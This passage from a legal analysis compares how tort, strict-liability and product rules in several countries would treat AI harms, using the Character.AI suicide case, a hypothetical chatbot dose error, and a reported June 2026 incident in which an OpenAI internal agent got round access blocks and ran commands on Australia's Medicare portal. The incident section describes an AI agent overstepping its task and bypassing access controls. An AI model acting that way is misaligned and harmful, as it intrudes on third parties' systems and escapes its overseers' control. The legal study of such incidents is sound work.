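If a state misses the deadline for transposing the directive, a victim there cannot rely on it directly against a private company. National judges must instead interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law permits. A Polish judge might have to decide whether a program can be a "movable thing", although the Civil Code defines things as material objects. At least for a while, treating software as a product could depend on the kind of interpretation the directive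 was meant to replace.

A chatbot that reached the market in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, even if it causes an accident in 2028, unless a court treats a later version as a new product. Developers change their models so often that courts will probably have to decide how large an update must be to count as a new product.

### Finding a defect without a fixed purpose

It is much harder to say what safety people are entitled to expect from a system that writes poems, corrects tax forms and answers questions about medicines than from a smoke alarm, which a court can judge by whether it reports smoke. According to the Polish memorandum, a product is not dangerous merely because it fails to do what its buyer wanted, unless its function is to prevent harm. A program that only does triage arguably has that function, but a general-purpose chatbot does not, even though it is foreseeable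 that people will ask it about chest pain.

One wrong answer from a chatbot does not show a defect in the way that one exploding bottle does. Suppose a chatbot answers 9,990 out of 10,000 questions about doses correctly. A court could call each of the ten wrong answers a malfunction, or find that the public can reasonably expect no better. Comparing the chatbot with a later model will not settle whether it was defective, because a product is not defective solely because a better one exists. A claimant would have a stronger case if she pointed to a missing safeguard, such as a check on extreme doses, than if she relied on the error rate alone.

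According to the new directive's preamble, information, unlike software, is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A developer could argue that a chatbot's advice is information, like a wrong dose in a medical handbook. The better answer seems to be that a claim over such advice concerns the software that generated it, because a handbook does not write a new answer for each reader. No EU court appears to have decided this question under the directive.

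### American rulings on chatbots

American judges have faced the same distinction without a statute that settles what counts as a product. The American Law Institute's restatement of product liability defines a product as tangible personal property, but it also lets courts include other things by analogy, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way.

In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. The company argued that its app was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the claim proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she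 held the app to be a product where the claim arises from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

The judge reasoned that the conversations that allegedly harmed Setzer were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This reasoning is easy to apply to a design choice, such as an app's failure to check its users' ages. It is harder to apply to a model's output, which is language but results from training, which is part of the design. If a chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, the patient's lawyer will blame the training, and the company's lawyer will argue that the answer is expression.

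According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), *Garcia* extended an approach from social media addiction lawsuits, in which courts look at how a platform works and is designed. The ruling has limited authority because the judge had to assume at that stage that the mother's allegations were true, and the parties later settled on confidential terms, so no jury or appeal court considered the claim. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that such early victories may give claimants false hope, but also that the lawsuits could destroy the AI industry.

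Other defendants still dispute that their software is a product. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. The second argument is stronger, because a manufacturer is not necessarily liable for a murder even if its product has a proven design defect.

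Eight state attorneys general and several private claimants filed new suits against OpenAI in one week of October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Congress could settle by statute whether software is a product, but it does not appear to have done so. At the end of September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI when people misuse it, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

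## The same two accidents under every rule

The rules are easier to compare when each is applied to the same two accidents. The first is a real one from June 2026, in which an AI agent intruded into an Australian government system. The second is an invented case in which a clinic's chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. In this timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal of Medicare,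 Australia's public health insurance. According to the AI Incident Database, it reportedly got round repeated access blocks.

OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. The government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government did not believe the agent had reached personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported possible intrusions into three other government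 systems.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company took another four weeks to email an address that Services Australia keeps for public tip-offs. Staff found the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. It also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), which called the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded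 that it had handled the incident badly (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)).

If Services Australia sued OpenAI for the cost of investigating the breach and securing the server, that loss would be purely financial unless a court treated the test file as damage to the server. The defendant would be easy to identify because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user.

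### The clinic's wrong dose

A clinic offers its patients a chatbot that a software company built on another company's general-purpose model. A patient asks how many tablets of a new medicine he should take, and the chatbot's answer is ten times the right dose. He takes that many and suffers lasting kidney damage.

In the variant, he pays for ten times as many tablets as he needs, but a pharmacist warns him before he takes any. He is unhurt, but he loses money because the pharmacy will not take the tablets back.

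### Who would pay

In the table, each accident happens in the country whose rule is applied, and the chatbot reaches the market after 8 December 2026, when the new EU product rules take effect. Fault liability comes first, and the other rules follow the order of their sections, from the German list ("Electricity and airships") to defective products ("Software as a product"). Names in brackets show who would pay. Nearly all the results are predictions, because courts have hardly begun to decide such cases.

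| Rule | Agent in the portal | Wrong dose, injury | Wrong dose, money only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Open (OpenAI): does the country compensate pure economic loss? | Open (clinic, software company or developer): proof of carelessness | Open (clinic): careless statement and reasonable reliance |
| German list | Fails: no statute names AI | Fails: no statute names AI | Fails: no statute names AI |
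| Austrian analogy | Probably fails: only financial loss | Open (clinic): is such a chatbot regularly dangerous? | Probably fails: only financial loss |
| Poland, Article 435 | Fails: type of business | Fails: type of business | Fails: type of business |
| Italy, Article 2050 | Open (OpenAI): is the activity dangerous? | Open, with good prospects (clinic): is the activity dangerous? | Open (clinic): does the rule cover a loss unrelated to the danger? |
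| England, *Rylands* | Fails: no escape from land | Fails: bodily injury not covered | Fails: no harm to land |
| US, section 20 | Fails: no physical harm | Fails: care removes most of the risk, and chatbots are common | Fails: no physical harm |
| France, Article 1242 | Open (OpenAI): is a program a thing? | Probably fails: special rules take priority | Open (software company or developer): is a program a thing, and who keeps it? |
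| Employer's liability for the software's own act | Fails: no person committed a wrong | Fails: no person committed a wrong | Fails: no person committed a wrong |
| England, non-delegable duty | Fails: the agency was not in OpenAI's care | Succeeds if the software company was careless (clinic) | Probably fails: the duty protects the patient's safety |
| Animals, common law by analogy | Probably fails: what OpenAI knew in June | Probably fails: wrong answers are normal for chatbots | Probably fails: wrong answers are normal for chatbots |
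| Animals, Polish Article 431 by analogy | Fails: only financial loss | Open (clinic): proof of careful supervision, or fairness | Fails: only financial loss |
| EU product directive | Fails: the claimant is not a natural person | Succeeds if he shows a defect, with the help of presumptions (software company or developer) | Fails: only financial loss |
| US product liability | Fails: OpenAI had not sold or distributed the agent | Open (software company or developer): is a chatbot a product? | Fails: no injury or damaged property |

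The first column is the most surprising, because most of the rules would not help Services Australia even though it could probably show that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI let an agent without the usual safeguards reach the internet and took weeks to notice what it had done, but Services Australia lost only money. Ramakrishnan explains that American negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing economic loss only in narrow circumstances. Polish law does not compensate such loss. Italy and France have no such general exclusion, so the agency's best claim there might be an ordinary fault claim, and it would gain little from a strict rule.

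In common-law countries, the patient who wasted money on tablets is in a better position than the agency. The tribunal in the Air Canada case compensated a customer for a purely financial loss because the airline had carelessly given him false information. A clinic knows the right dose, just as an airline knows its fares. Nobody at OpenAI told Services Australia anything that it relied on, so this exception for careless statements does not help the agency.

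In Poland the patient would have to sue the clinic in contract, where the clinic must prove it was not at fault. The price of useless tablets looks like an ordinary financial loss, which contract law covers. But Lerman-Balsaux and colleagues expect that most losses customers suffer from such errors will go uncompensated because they will be purely economic or non-financial.

American product liability fails in the Medicare case because it applies only to products that someone sells or otherwise distributes, and this agent never left the company. Ramakrishnan counts such internal use among the main gaps in product liability for AI, because some of the largest risks may arise before a model is released. The EU directive covers companies that develop a product for their own use. If a similar agent had broken into a home server in Lyon and deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim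 under the directive, but a government agency could not.

In France, the injured patient may do worse under Article 1242 than the agency. The article's general rule on things does not apply where a special rule does, and medical accidents and defective products both have special rules. No special rule obviously covers the agent's intrusion, so the agency could at least argue that the agent was a thing in OpenAI's keeping.

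Under Poland's Article 435, a steelworks that ran the clinic for its employees would be strictly liable, as the railway would be for its chatbot. An independent clinic using the same chatbot would not be.

The date of a breach matters under the common-law rule on animals. In June, OpenAI may not have known that its agents attacked outsiders. After its review in August, it could no longer claim ignorance, so an identical breach in October might have led to strict liability.

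Both claimants may also receive less because of their own mistakes. Under Article 362 of the Polish Civil Code, a court can reduce compensation if the victim contributed to the harm, and victims are expected to limit the harm they suffer. Lerman-Balsaux and colleagues think, for example, that a patient who gets an abnormal result from an AI system should consult another professional. A patient who swallowed twenty tablets although the leaflet in the box said two might lose part of his compensation. OpenAI could argue that Services Australia's server should not have accepted commands from a public web page.

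Official supervision of a test might not help the victim. Under the EU's AI Act, companies can try out systems in a regulatory sandbox, a test environment that a public authority oversees. They remain liable for harm to outsiders, but Lerman-Balsaux and colleagues doubt that a Polish court could find a company at fault if it had followed the authority's guidance. If the Medicare agent had escaped from such a test, the victim could have found it harder to prove fault.

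### Which features defeat which rules

#### Behaviour that nobody wrote

This feature weakens fault liability most. A claimant who proves that a developer tested too little must also show that more testing would have prevented the injury. Weil argues that this may be difficult with opaque models, and sees the difficulty as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that American courts relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1998 case about a drug overdose, Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. This rule would help the kidney patient if he could show that nobody had tested the chatbot on doses.

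The Medicare breach shows how much a victim depends on the developer for evidence. OpenAI found the breach by searching its own records, and Services Australia confirmed the weakness only after OpenAI pointed it out. This dependence is less of a problem under the rules on things and natural-force enterprises, since they do not require a careless act.

#### No fixed purpose

Rules that classify an activity before they consider the accident are hard to apply to a system without a fixed purpose. These include the Italian and American rules on dangerous activities and, in a different way, the test for a defective product, which depends on what people can expect the product to do. The Medicare agent's task was desk research, which no court would call dangerous, but the agent ended up running commands on a government server.

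It also makes an employee's job description a poor model. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent sent to buy party supplies that defrauds an unrelated stranger on the way. Treating the fraud as part of the job would greatly extend vicarious liability, even if courts accepted that software can have a job.

#### Change after release

The common-law rule on animals mostly fails when AI models change between versions, because liability depends on whether the keeper knew the particular animal's tendency. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises after its July test (see "Liability for animals"), the tendency to attack outsiders rose and then fell across Anthropic's versions and kept rising across OpenAI's. A keeper who judged each version by the previous one would have underestimated the tendency in some versions and overestimated it in others.

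The EU directive handles change better than the older rules, because a manufacturer remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce.

#### Identical copies in wide use

The American rule on abnormally dangerous activities excludes common ones, so a widely used chatbot falls outside it. Wide use also affects the animal rule, because one incident can give thousands of deployers the knowledge of danger that makes them liable.

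Models from different companies can also fail in similar ways, as both developers' models did in the institute's exercises. That may lower what the public can expect of a product, since a developer could argue that its rivals do no better. But claimants can use a test that finds the wrong dose in one copy of the clinic's chatbot as good evidence about every other copy of the same version, whereas a nurse's mistake proves nothing about her colleagues.

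#### Harm through information

Rules that depend on physical force or movement, such as Article 435 and *Rylands*, do not cover harm caused by information. Information also causes many purely financial losses, and the product directive covers financial loss only when it follows from an injury or other covered damage.

Lerman-Balsaux and colleagues distinguish two kinds of invented answer. Some contradict material the system had been given, as when an airline's chatbot contradicts the airline's own terms. Others cannot be checked against that material. If the clinic had given its chatbot the correct dosing table, the patient could more easily show that somebody should have caught the mistake.

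Ramakrishnan uses a similar contrast to argue against vicarious liability. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If it made the answer up, a court might call it negligent by analogy with a professional. If it copied the answer from a faulty database supplied by its developer, the court would have to decide whether the model should have distrusted its own developer. He considers it absurd for the developer's liability to depend on that question, and it is hard to disagree. It should depend on whether the developer was careless in providing the information.

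#### Split control

The French concept of a keeper is hardest to apply, and a single employer hardest to identify, when several companies share control. Neither problem arises in the Medicare breach, because OpenAI held every role, but the clinic's patient faces three companies that can blame one another.

Under Article 441 of the Polish Civil Code, if more than one company is liable, each owes the patient the whole sum. A company that paid without being at fault can recover the money from the one at fault. But the patient must still prove that at least one company is liable.

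This problem can arise under product liability even when only one company is involved. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that sells chatbots and uses a separate internal model to monitor all of them for misuse. If the monitoring fails, a court applying product rules has to decide whether the monitoring model was part of the product. Under negligence, the court can judge the design, testing and monitoring together.

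#### No legal personality or assets

Vicarious liability fails because, unlike the rules on things, animals and products, it needs a person who committed a wrong. The gap is especially clear at the portal. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk*, its policy for people who find weaknesses, does not allow even well-meaning outsiders to test its systems. If an OpenAI employee had deliberately done what the agent did, the agency could have sued the company for that employee's wrong. Criminal and privacy law may also apply, as Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* discusses, but a conviction would not in itself compensate the agency.

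Ramakrishnan proposes closing this gap within negligence law. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. The duty would cover financial and emotional harm. It would fit the Medicare breach well, except that OpenAI had not released the agent, so a court would have to extend the duty to internal use.

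### Codes, case law and who wins

Countries with civil codes and those that rely on precedent often reach the same result through different rules. Services Australia would have no strict liability claim for dangerous activities in Germany, because no statute names AI agents, and none in the United States, because the agent did no physical harm. An English clinic can be liable for a careless software supplier under a duty that judges developed for schoolchildren and patients. A German clinic may be liable for the same supplier under section 278 of the Civil Code if it used the supplier to perform its contract with the patient.

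The burden of proof is another example. If American judges adopted the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's proposal, their rule would be close to the Italian code's. The Italian rule applies only to dangerous activities and his only to obvious malfunctions, but a trial over the wrong dose could go much the same way under either.

A closed list favours defendants whose technology is not on it. German companies that use AI agents can predict that strict liability will not apply, and insurers can set premiums accordingly. Once lawmakers add a technology, however, victims may do better than anywhere else. The EU product directive is such a list because it names software, and it gives the injured patient the strongest claim in the table. But its precise scope also excludes Services Australia and the patient who lost only money.

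General clauses favour victims of technologies that lawmakers have not yet considered. Italy and France are the only countries in the table where the agency has an open strict claim against OpenAI. These clauses disadvantage the first defendants, who learn from a judgment that their activity was dangerous or that their program was a thing. Later companies can at least take precautions or buy insurance.

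Case-by-case reasoning tends to favour claimants with sympathetic facts and good lawyers, and it produces rules only when someone litigates to the end. A Florida judge treated a chatbot app as a product in a case about a child's death, but the case settled before an appeal court could consider the question. Companies facing many similar claims have a reason to settle the ones they are likely to lose. Small claims can still reach a decision, as Air Canada's dispute over a few hundred dollars did.

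Whether a country has a civil code is a poor guide to the outcome of either accident. Poland and Italy both have one, but the agency's claim would fail in Poland and might succeed in Italy. The agency's prospects depend more on how the law treats financial loss, and the injured patient's depend most on whether the legislature has named software. In Australia, the High Court has absorbed the strict rule on dangerous things into negligence. To recover its costs in court, Services Australia would probably have to show that OpenAI was careless and that Australian law protects it against a purely financial loss.
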